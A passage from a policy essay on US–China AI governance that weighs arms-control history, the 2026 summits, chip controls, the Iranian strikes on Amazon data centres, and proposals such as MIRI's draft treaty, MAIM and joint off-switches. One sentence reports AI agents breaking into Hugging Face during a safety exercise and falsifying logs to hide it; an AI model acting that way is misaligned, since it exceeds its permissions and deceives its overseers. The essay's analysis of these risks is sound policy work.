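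The United States then used a build-up to help its negotiators. In 1969 Richard Nixon asked for money for a missile defence system, arguing partly that he would need something to trade, and the Senate preserved the programme by a single vote. In May 1972 he and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each country agreed to leave most of its cities undefended by limiting itself to two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece. The two countries cut the limit to one site each in 1974.

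Threats and agreement coexisted for the thirty years of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and one of its terms made this easier. Even while threatening each other with annihilation, both sides promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance, and not to deliberately hide things from them. The satellites were fairly good at detecting large objects. In 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar in Siberia that broke the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation.

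The treaty did not stop the competition in offensive weapons. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads, and both countries were learning to fit several on one missile. The United States had justified these multiple warheads partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences, yet it kept deploying them after the treaty limited those defences to almost nothing. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 15,000 warheads in 1972 to about 40,000 in 1986. The American total fell slightly as the army retired older short-range weapons, but its number of long-range warheads also grew.

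Defenders of the ABM Treaty say that the build-up would have been worse without it, because each side would have needed extra missiles to defeat the other's defences. Critics say that mutual vulnerability was supposed to make more weapons pointless and plainly didn't. We can't test what would have happened without the treaty, but the figures do show that states can keep an agreement while racing in whatever it leaves out. An AI treaty that capped chips would leave out better algorithms, which are harder to count than warheads. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build defences against smaller nuclear powers.

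### NATO's offer and threat of 1979

From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO responded by deciding to station 572 American missiles in Europe from late 1983 and, in the meantime, to have the United States offer talks on limiting such missiles on both sides. This is probably the closest historical model for a combined strategy, because the same document contained both the offer and the threat, and it specified how many missiles would be deployed and when.

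For years the offer seemed to have failed. Formal talks opened in November 1981, when Ronald Reagan proposed that both sides give up these missiles altogether. The Soviet Union refused to scrap missiles it had already deployed in return for NATO not deploying its own. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but both governments rejected it. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Soviet forces raised their readiness that month during a NATO exercise, although historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack.

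Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each country's inspectors watched the other.

One explanation for the INF Treaty is NATO's firmness. Once the American missiles were in place, some of them able to hit Soviet targets within about ten minutes, the Soviet Union had something to gain by trading away its own. Another is that Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and thought Soviet security did not require matching every Western weapon. A third is the huge protests in Western Europe, which helped push Reagan towards proposing zero missiles. Some of his officials expected Moscow to refuse, and he could hardly withdraw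 the offer once Gorbachev accepted.

The timing suggests that the missiles alone did not produce the treaty, since Gorbachev's two predecessors faced the same deployment and did not give way. But without the deployment, the United States would have had no missiles of this kind to give up, and Gorbachev would have had to justify to his generals a one-sided cut. Most likely, the threat shaped the treaty's terms and a change of leadership made it possible. A government that copied NATO might therefore have to wait through a long and dangerous period for a partner who wanted a deal, and most people who worry about superintelligence think they have less time than the eight years this took.

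NATO's threat also differed from sabotage because NATO threatened to deploy its own weapons rather than attack the SS-20s. The Soviet Union could therefore show inspectors its missiles in 1988 without much fear that NATO would use the visit to choose targets for a raid. The equivalent in AI would be a threat to build more computing capacity unless the rival accepted limits. This would be easier to combine with inspections than a threat of sabotage, but it would work by carrying on an arms race until the rival agreed to stop. Both sides' missile numbers kept rising between 1979 and the treaty, and the SS-20 force grew from somewhat over 100 to about 400.

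### How far the cases transfer

Nuclear agreements have mostly limited things that inspectors can count. The IAEA knew Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, and the INF Treaty listed every missile it covered. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but a chip may be doing something harmless, whereas highly enriched uranium has few harmless uses. A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy to another building before an attack, so destroying a data centre may not destroy the model that prompted the attack. Inspectors can lose track of even countable material once they have to leave, as happened with Iran's uranium.

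In all four cases the government also ran the programme, so a leader who agreed to stop it could order that. Most advanced AI belongs to companies. Their government may know less about their work than a foreign spy does, and would need new laws to make them keep a promise. Private ownership would not protect them from attack, as Iranian strikes on commercial data centres in 2026 showed, but it could give outsiders another way to apply pressure. France might have stopped Iraq by withholding fuel. In the 1970s, according to RAND, the United States used its influence as a protector to keep South Korea from buying a French plant for extracting plutonium and to make Taiwan shut down a reactor. The few companies that make advanced chips have some of the same power that France had over Iraq, though less over a country that is learning to make its own chips.

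The biggest difference is in the strength of the targets. Outside ongoing wars, states have attacked the nuclear programmes of Iraq, Syria and Iran, all weaker countries. Fuhrmann adds that none of the countries struck before they had nuclear weapons was a democracy. When the target was a great power, planners drew up options and leaders declined them, as the United States did with China in the early 1960s and the Soviet Union did in 1969. China and the United States are both nuclear powers, so their situation is more like the cases where leaders decided against attacking, and like the treaties of 1972 and 1987. Neither side won the other's signature on those treaties by threatening to disable its programme. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that such threats could bring a reluctant equal to accept inspections, but these cases offer no clear precedent. The closest is Iran in 2015, and Iran was far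 weaker than the countries pressing it.

Even a weak target can do great harm in return. Iran could not protect its enrichment plants, but it caused a global fuel shortage by closing the Strait of Hormuz.

A delay of one or two years is modest for a nuclear programme that has run for decades, but in AI it could decide who is ahead or give researchers a much better chance of making a dangerous system safe. Sabotage that counts as a partial failure in the nuclear record might therefore count as a success in AI. But the United States and China are both at the advanced end of Braut-Hegghammer's scale, with the engineers, money and industry to rebuild, and she expects an attack on a programme at that end to speed it up.

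## What governments and analysts did in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. Throughout the year the American government restricted China's access to advanced chips, and in August a Washington think tank considered how the United States might attack Chinese AI projects. The government was therefore already combining diplomacy with economic pressure, but the most explicit discussion of attacks came from outside it.

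### Chip controls as pressure

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the thinking behind the chip controls. After ChatGPT's release, important people in the Biden administration grew worried about AGI. Many in Washington came to believe that it was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. MAIM starts from similar beliefs, but the United States chose to slow China down by limiting its access to chips.

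The controls seem to have had some effect. In April 2026 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a congressional committee that Chinese AI companies were short of computing power because of both the controls and a lack of money. Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. China would probably have had fewer chips than the United States even without the controls.

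Early in 2026 the Trump administration loosened the export controls and let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. According to *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), it did so in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. It could instead have asked for limits on Chinese AI research or for inspections. By Schelling's definition, the controls are closer to brute force than to coercion, because the United States has not said what behaviour China could change to have them lifted. They could become coercive if the United States offered to lift a specific restriction in return for a specific limit.

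Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that tightening the controls will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Self-sufficiency would also make new Chinese chips harder to track under a treaty. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of CNAS would respond by also restricting the equipment China needs to make chips, which could limit its production for years.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

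On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel renewed their attack on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to companies and governments. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site in Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, counts all three as struck, and an Iranian news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site deliberately.

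The data centres went offline, which disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Neither RUSI nor Kahn says how long the outages lasted, but their length would be a poor guide to how long sabotage could delay an AI project. AWS advised its customers to move their work to data centres outside the war zone, and a bank that did so could be running again long before anyone repaired the building. A company training an advanced AI system could do the same only if it had thousands of suitable chips available elsewhere.

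RUSI's analysts think Iran may have wanted to make the war expensive for Gulf states and American technology companies, to disrupt or learn about military use of the data centres, and to make ordinary people feel the effects of the conflict. They think it very unlikely that Iran knew whether these data centres were used for military work. The American armed forces use AWS, and run Anthropic's AI model Claude on it for some intelligence tasks, but it was unclear whether the strikes affected this use.

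This was apparently the first deliberate air attack on commercial data centres, but it did not test sabotage deterrence. Iran was already at war, and none of the motives RUSI suggests involves stopping a superintelligence project. Iran had not asked Amazon or its host governments to give up any AI research, so they could not have avoided the attack by doing so. The American response also does not show how a nuclear power would react to sabotage in peacetime, because the United States was already bombing Iran.

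Wildeford and Delaney doubted MAIM partly because governments regard firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. That attitude may weaken now that a country has done it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, expects such attacks to become more common as AI becomes more important.

Hardening data centres, which Hendrycks and Khoja believe reveals hostile intentions, has become weaker evidence of a secret bid for superintelligence. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defences. A company that installs them now has an obvious reason unrelated to such a bid.

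RUSI also describes a legal problem for wartime sabotage. Armed forces may attack a site with both civilian and military uses only if, among other conditions, the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. But cloud companies do not publish client lists and can move work between buildings, so an attacker can rarely tell what it would destroy. A government that wanted to disable one AI project in a shared data centre would face the same uncertainty and might also shut down a hospital's records.

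### A proposal to plan for stopping China

*Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS on 27 August 2026, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers how the United States and China would compete over it. It was written by Jacob Stokes, a national security official under Barack Obama. Stokes recommends that the American government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal or copy the technology if China develops it first. Stokes also wants the government to discuss AGI with China and American allies through diplomatic channels. Stokes thinks rivalry and the need to coordinate will always be in tension, and that officials have to manage both.

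News coverage concentrated on the passages about attacks. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) explains that these passages discuss a hypothetical in which the United States is a "laggard state" that has fallen behind China. Such a state could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltrating them or by cyberattack, and Stokes thinks that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Missiles and bombs are the last option, and TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the report's warning that this "final option would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk".

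CNAS recommends an exercise, which might well conclude that the United States should not intervene. TechRadar's headline makes the recommendation sound like a call to start bombing. However, at an event the following week, Stokes said that agencies such as the Department of Defense should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify intervention.

Some of the report's own findings weaken the case for attacking. Stokes argues that AGI would not bring dominance automatically, because a country would have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and might fail. AGI might also emerge gradually and out of sight, leaving the United States unsure when to act. AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities, but Stokes thinks it might never become the overriding goal it is in Silicon Valley.

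The CNAS proposal also differs from MAIM in what would trigger a response. Under MAIM, a red line at an intelligence recursion could apply to every country. Under the CNAS proposal, the trigger would be Chinese progress towards AGI, while the United States continued its own. China could then avoid attack only by staying behind, and American diplomats who wanted to discuss shared dangers would first have to explain why the United States was exempt.

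Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, replied in an editorial that talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and warned that the report's ideas could enter official policy the same way. The newspaper called the report evidence that American efforts to contain Chinese technology were turning into "fantasies of force", and said it made open international cooperation on AI more urgent.

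The editorial shows how a threat can start to do diplomatic harm before any government has made it. It appeared in a state newspaper, but it was not a government statement and may have exaggerated its alarm for effect. Mueller warned that foreign audiences look for evidence that fits their existing suspicions, and a report by a former official is easy to read as a preview of policy. The harm was evidently limited, because Xi travelled to Washington later in September.

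### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

The table sets what the two governments reported from each summit beside the pressure on China at the time.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account | Pressure on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | A "constructive relationship of strategic stability" | "Constructive exchanges" on AI, with a government dialogue to follow | Chip controls, loosened to allow H200 sales |
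| Washington, 24 September | A dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents | The countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", which must stay under human control | Chip controls, plus the CNAS report, which was not policy |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans involved in any military decision that AI makes | AI "remains under human control" | Chip controls, which the United States had just tightened |

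The White House published the American wording from May in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), and South China Morning Post (2026) quoted the Chinese wording from a foreign ministry spokesman. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine about how great powers should behave.

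In July, news broke that American and Chinese officials would hold talks on AI before Xi's visit. The talks would be the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chinese state media said the Americans had asked for the talks because China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries and they feared it was winning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before the summit, publicly gave a different reason, saying that the two leading AI powers needed more transparency about incidents that cross borders.

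The September summit produced the most specific commitments. According to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said that the two countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which would next meet by November, and had "agreed to establish" a channel for incidents. China said, less definitely, that they "can continue" their dialogue.

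The name of the dialogue is misleading. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake, and American documents now use the term for AI in general. The incident channel would therefore cover the AI systems that companies already sell, and nothing in the September announcement limits the development of AI far more capable than humans. At Shenzhen, Trump said the two leaders had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into its definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

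Bessent gave the fullest American account of what they did agree there. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi spoke more broadly about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. A promise about military decisions would be more useful than a general principle, but only if both governments thought they had made it.

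Implementation has been uneven. The leaders chartered a Board of Trade in May and had it running by September. The AI channel was still only a promise then, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Rediff's report from Shenzhen describes shared principles but no working channel. The chip controls, however, were in force, and Bessent said they would continue.

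McGuire thinks this may be close to the most the relationship can support, as long as China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Neither government seems eager to slow down for the other. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* reported that Trump signalled before the September summit that Washington did not want to slow AI development.

### What an incident channel could do

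A few weeks after the September agreement, Erica Lonergan classed it as a set of confidence-building measures rather than arms control in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), because it has no means of verification or enforcement and does not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and see a little more of what the other is doing, so that an accident is less likely to start a war. By this standard, the agreement could succeed without bringing a treaty any closer.

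Accidents gave the American and Chinese governments a reason to want a channel between them. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their tracks by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might take it for an American attack. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a private channel to China for this kind of situation.

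Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up a hotline, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident had to be before one notified the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the system.

Two scholars published more detailed proposals shortly before the September summit. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises their ideas:

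- Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.
- Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and would protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.
- Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different rules.

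Jiang's "red lines" are limits on what AI may do by itself, not triggers for sabotage. Sisson's rule would still allow a human official to order the sabotage of a data centre. Jiang's protection of infrastructure is harder to reconcile with sabotage. The strikes in the Gulf interrupted banking because banks run on commercial data centres, so a promise to spare the financial system would have to cover many of the data centres a government might want to disable.

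It is also doubtful whether anyone would answer the hotline. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Chinese officials wait for the top leadership to decide how to respond, which can take days, while an exchange of automated cyberattacks might be over in minutes.

Covert sabotage would damage the channel in a different way. If a large Chinese data centre failed and an American official called to deny responsibility, a Chinese government that knew the United States prepared deniable sabotage would have little reason to believe the denial. A government that wants both the channel and the option of sabotage would probably have to agree not to discuss sabotage on the channel, or promise not to lie about it there.

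### Whose policy is it?

Neither government has publicly endorsed Sisson's and Jiang's proposals, according to the Straits Times. Those proposals and the CNAS report come from people outside government, some of whom have influence there. The chip controls and the September commitments are actual policy. Confusing the two groups could easily make American policy look more aggressive or more cooperative than it is.

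Governments' official position on sabotage deterrence is unclear. The statements from the September and November summits that Lonergan, the Korea Times and Rediff quote neither endorse nor reject it. Two senior Chinese officials have discussed military AI in other settings, but they were talking about using AI in war, not about attacking a country to stop it from developing AI. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. In June the disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation.

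Officials may be silent because their government is preparing covert sabotage, because it has never considered the idea, or because it has already warned the other government in private. Unless such a warning exists, the two countries lack the communication about red lines and escalation that is supposed to keep a MAIM standoff stable.

### Why the sequence proves little

These events don't reliably show whether pressure helped diplomacy. A supporter of threats might point out that CNAS published its report four weeks before the September agreement, or that the United States tightened its chip controls just before Shenzhen and still got a statement about human control. A critic could answer that the two countries agreed on very little after all this pressure.

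The September talks were under way before the CNAS report appeared. The leaders had agreed on a dialogue in May, and the plan for a meeting was public by July. During the year, chip policy loosened before the first summit and tightened before the third, and the talks continued in both cases. The leaders also had other reasons to meet, including tariffs, a trade truce due to expire in January, and the oil supply during the war with Iran. Any effect of pressure on the AI talks would be hard to separate from these.

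There is also no comparison case, because nobody can observe the same summits without chip controls and no second pair of AI powers negotiated without them. The best substitute would be records from inside the talks. A record showing that Chinese negotiators withdrew an offer on the day the controls tightened, or asked the United States to promise not to attack their data centres, would be much stronger evidence than the order of events. Such records usually become public decades later, if at all.

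The year showed that two rivals can hold limited talks while one restricts the other's access to chips and its own think tanks discuss bombing. But the commitments they announced did not require either country to admit inspectors, declare its chips or reveal where it does its most advanced research. The talks never got as far as inspections, where a threat of attack would probably do the most harm.

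## Proposals that combine threats with agreements

Several published proposals try to settle in advance what should happen if one government asks to enter the other's data centre and is refused, a point the summits of 2026 never reached. Some back a treaty with a threat of sabotage held in reserve, some start with the threat and add agreements to it, and some give up attacks on AI projects and rely on resilience.

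### A treaty with force as its last resort

In a March 2023 magazine essay, Yudkowsky proposed that governments stop large training runs everywhere, including those of their own armed forces, track every AI chip sold, and lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improve. They would destroy a rogue data centre by air strike if necessary, even at some risk of nuclear war. He left open who would decide that a data centre was rogue, what evidence they would need, and what would protect a country that complied.

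His colleagues at MIRI later drafted a treaty that tries to answer these questions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which other powers might join later and which would act only by consensus. A technical body would run the system from day to day, subject to a veto by either country. The limits on training depend on how much computation a run uses:

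| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer gives inspectors access to its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and needs written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The cap is about a third of the computation DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. People could keep using the more powerful models that already exist, but nobody could retrain one with more than 10²³ operations.

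Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to a declared site. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own one. It would need about two years to reach the cap. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to declared sites. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips from members, which would give them a reason to join.

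The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and training at that level needs no approval. To enforce the ban, countries would interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, few enough for intelligence services to follow many of them.

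Informants may be essential for detecting treaty violations. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons while secretly employing some 40,000 people to develop them. Western governments did not grasp the scale of this work until defectors described it.

A country that suspected a violation would first ask for an explanation and could then request an inspection. Penalties would rise from extra monitoring to loss of hardware, sanctions and visa bans. If these measures failed, or there was no time for them, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber operations and chip seizures to military strikes. The attacker would need credible evidence that somebody was violating the treaty by working towards superintelligence. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the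 attack to gain territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the attack afterwards.

These conditions address Pauly's assurance problem more directly than MAIM does. In 2026, Iran had no such promise that its attackers would stop at its nuclear programme.

Scher and colleagues admit that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign the treaty now. They suggest working toward it in stages, beginning with a joint declaration and a promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Confidential yearly reports on the most consequential AI systems and advance notice of large training runs would come next. Binding limits would come only after those. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would fit among the early steps.

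But the draft is already becoming less effective. It mainly restricts training, because Scher and colleagues did not think the models of August 2025 could do much to advance AI research by themselves. If Rendall and colleagues are right that coding agents now show early signs of self-reinforcing progress, a country could move towards superintelligence by running models it already has. Inspectors would then need to know what people were asking those models to do, which Scher and colleagues expect to be far more intrusive than watching for training runs.

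A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, so Scher and colleagues also list ways to make leaving harder, including switches that would let each side shut down the other's chips.

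### Deterrence that matures into joint off-switches

MAIM's proposers have a similar device in mind but would start with the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja expect anyway. Once states were inspecting one another's AI projects, they might also install jointly controlled off-switches. The aim is to let AI advance at a similar, regulated pace in each country, whereas MIRI's draft would halt its advance for as long as safety research takes.

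An off-switch could be a mechanism built into a cluster that lets a foreign government disable it permanently. Chips could instead need a licence that several countries renew regularly, and stop working if one of them refuses to renew it. A country could also keep its most important data centres abroad, where the host could seize them, much like the escrow that Patell and Guest describe.

The rule for using the switch matters more than the engineering. If either country can use it alone, it can stop a rival that cheats, but it can also cripple that rival's economy in a dispute over Taiwan. If both have to agree, neither can misuse the switch, but a country that is cheating can refuse. The decision could instead go to a group of other countries, provided both rivals trust the group.

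A reversible switch has a large advantage over sabotage because mistakes do less harm. In the invented monitoring example earlier, sabotage after a single alarm seemed worthwhile to anyone who thought missing a violation was more than about 2.4 times as bad as sabotaging an innocent project. If a two-week pause did an innocent owner a tenth as much harm as sabotage, and stopped a guilty one just as well, that threshold would fall to about 0.24. A government could then act on weak evidence and use the two weeks to look for better evidence, but it might also be tempted to use the switch far too often.

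It is hard to see why a country would accept such a switch. After perhaps years of threats, it would have to let its rival install the device in the data centres that run its banks and hospitals, and trust that nobody would steal the means of activating it. By MAIM's own logic, the switch could replace a dangerous form of vulnerability with a safer one, because these data centres are already exposed to malware and missiles. But the rival would have to give up those weapons, and no inspector could confirm that it had, because it needs them for other purposes. The switch might therefore only add to the country's exposure.

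### Shared enforcement through an international body

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy extends MAIM by giving most of the world's frontier computing power to a new international organisation. The organisation would put the chips in a few closely monitored sites far from cities and develop advanced AI there. Member states would use its models for approved purposes and share the resulting technology. They would gradually regain control of computing power as the situation became safer, with quotas that might reflect population and need. Poorer countries would therefore get a share of the benefits, which MAIM does not offer them.

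Its institutional model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of six countries under a common authority. The founders had working institutions a little over two years after announcing the plan in May 1950. But West Germany had recently lost a war and was still under Allied occupation, and neither the United States nor China has a comparable reason to give up control of a leading industry.

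The organisation could punish a violation by withholding its best models, then all its advanced models, and finally computing power. Its members could also act without it. A minority, perhaps 30 per cent, could shut down a dangerous cluster remotely, and in an extreme case a single state could attack the site. These options guard against a great power that protects its own project, and against the organisation itself if somebody takes control of it.

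Adding enforcers makes punishment more likely, but also makes mistaken attacks more likely. In the earlier example of sabotage as a choice, a state held back from racing if the chance of sabotage when it raced was at least 0.5 plus half the chance of sabotage when it complied. Suppose that each enforcer attacks a cheat 30 per cent of the time and wrongly attacks a complying state 5 per cent of the time. A single enforcer does not deter, because 30 per cent is below the 52.5 per cent needed. If five enforcers decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks a cheat is 83 per cent, which is above the required 61 per cent. But a complying state would face a 23 per cent chance of a mistaken attack. If each enforcer made mistakes 20 per cent of the time instead, that chance would rise to 67 per cent and deterrence would narrowly fail.

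A further problem with the 30 per cent threshold is that any three countries in an organisation of ten could shut down a cluster. Military allies might vote together, so China would probably see the rule as letting the West shut down Chinese clusters. The United States would have the same worry about China and its partners.

The most contentious part is how to get there. France, Britain and other European countries would form an initial coalition and strengthen their nuclear forces. They would then warn every country, including the United States, that they might act against anyone who developed AI past certain thresholds outside a cooperative framework. The thresholds would stay vague, and the responses would escalate from market restrictions to cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.

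The strategy's proposer calls this a warning, because it singles out no country and comes with an offer to cooperate. By Schelling's account it is still coercion, since the harm depends on what the other side does. It is also compellence, the harder kind of coercion, because it demands that the United States hand over something it already has. An American president might well doubt that France would fire missiles at a nuclear-armed ally. The reply is that a strike would come only after many milder steps, and that the main purpose of the warnings is to get the public and officials to take the danger seriously while there is still time to negotiate. The proposer remains unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

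### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr calls the alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium", and it centres on making each society and its AI facilities harder to harm. It also includes the promise, described earlier, that the United States and China would not attack each other's AI progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects a growing series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus or an AI system causing damage that nobody intended. Bombing Chinese data centres would do little about most of these dangers, while a promise not to attack the data centres might make China more willing to help. Mazarr does not expect the promise to overcome mistrust by itself, but sees it as a basis for further confidence-building measures.

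Under Resilient Equilibrium, each country would keep the means to retaliate if somebody attacked its AI industry, so the threat protects AI projects instead of endangering them. This is much easier to reconcile with diplomacy than a threat of sabotage, because a country can avoid retaliation by not attacking, without having to open its data centres or prove anything about its research.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy takes its name from nuclear planning, where riding out an attack meant surviving it without having to respond at once. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller recalls that both superpowers feared a disarming surprise attack in the 1950s. By the late 1960s their weapons were much more likely to survive one, so leaders in a crisis could wait before responding. Frelinger and Mueller want leaders to have similar time to respond in the AI competition. They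 would make the AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against new weapons that a rival might develop with AI.

Mueller compares the AI transition to shooting rapids, because a government has limited influence over how fast the technology moves and cannot see far ahead. Its main task is to keep the boat upright, rather than to win the race or slow it down. On this view, both MAIM and the MIRI treaty assume more control over AI's progress than governments have.

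Scher and colleagues think resilience is useful but insufficient. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may make attack so easy that no defence can keep up. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might get the new tools first. American resilience would also not stop another country from losing control of a superintelligence. Mazarr's answer depends on the forecast of gradual progress, which would leave time to adapt. If that forecast is wrong, the strategy cannot stop the project that caused the danger.

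### The designs compared

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Mature MAIM | Multi-Sovereign strategy | Resilience (Mazarr, AGI Rideout) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Any member | Any state with the means | The organisation, a minority of its members, or one state in an extreme case | The victim of an attack may retaliate |
| Trigger and evidence | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty | An apparent bid for dominance, above all an intelligence recursion; spies at first, inspectors later | Forbidden AI work or misuse; monitoring of the shared sites, plus national intelligence | An attack, traced to its source |
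| Promise to a complying state | It can keep its monitored chips, and others may use force only to stop superintelligence | Others will leave less threatening AI work alone | A share of computing power, AI models and new technology | Under Mazarr's pledge, nobody will attack its AI projects |
| Hardening | Security against theft, but no hiding or scattering of large clusters | Discouraged when it looks like preparation for a breakout | Remote, exposed sites with off-switches | Encouraged, including hidden and dispersed sites |
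| How it ends | When researchers can show that superintelligence would be safe; a country can leave earlier if it gives up its large clusters | No set end, but it fails if projects become too hard to disrupt | Members regain computing power, while monitoring continues | No set end; meant for the transition to advanced AI |

MAIM makes the weakest promise to complying states, because no text defines compliance. MIRI's draft defines it most precisely. The Multi-Sovereign strategy offers states the most in return for complying, but it leaves more countries able to attack by mistake.

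### A refused inspection

Suppose that American satellites find a building in western China that uses about 50 megawatts, enough to power roughly 50,000 H100 chips. The building is not on any list that China has published or shared. The private company that owns it says the building holds confidential customer data and refuses to let inspectors in. American intelligence agencies estimate a 46 per cent chance that dangerous research is happening there, the same probability as after a refusal in the earlier monitoring example.

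Whatever the design, much depends on whether the Chinese government can find out what the company is doing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theoretic model in which states first decide how closely to supervise their own AI industries and then whether to comply, race openly or cheat. A state that cannot monitor its own industry cannot prove that it is complying. If Beijing has no licences or audits to rely on, its assurance about the building will be worth little, even if sincere.

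Under MIRI's draft, the building would be illegal whatever it was doing, because a cluster that size has to be declared. The United States could therefore complain without first proving an intelligence recursion. China would have five days to explain, and if the Executive Council then called for an inspection, China would have to open the site within 24 hours. At the rate used earlier for a hidden site, 50,000 H100s could pass the training cap in about 14 hours and reach ten times the cap in six days. That would be a serious breach, but Scher and colleagues chose a low cap partly to leave room for delays like this.

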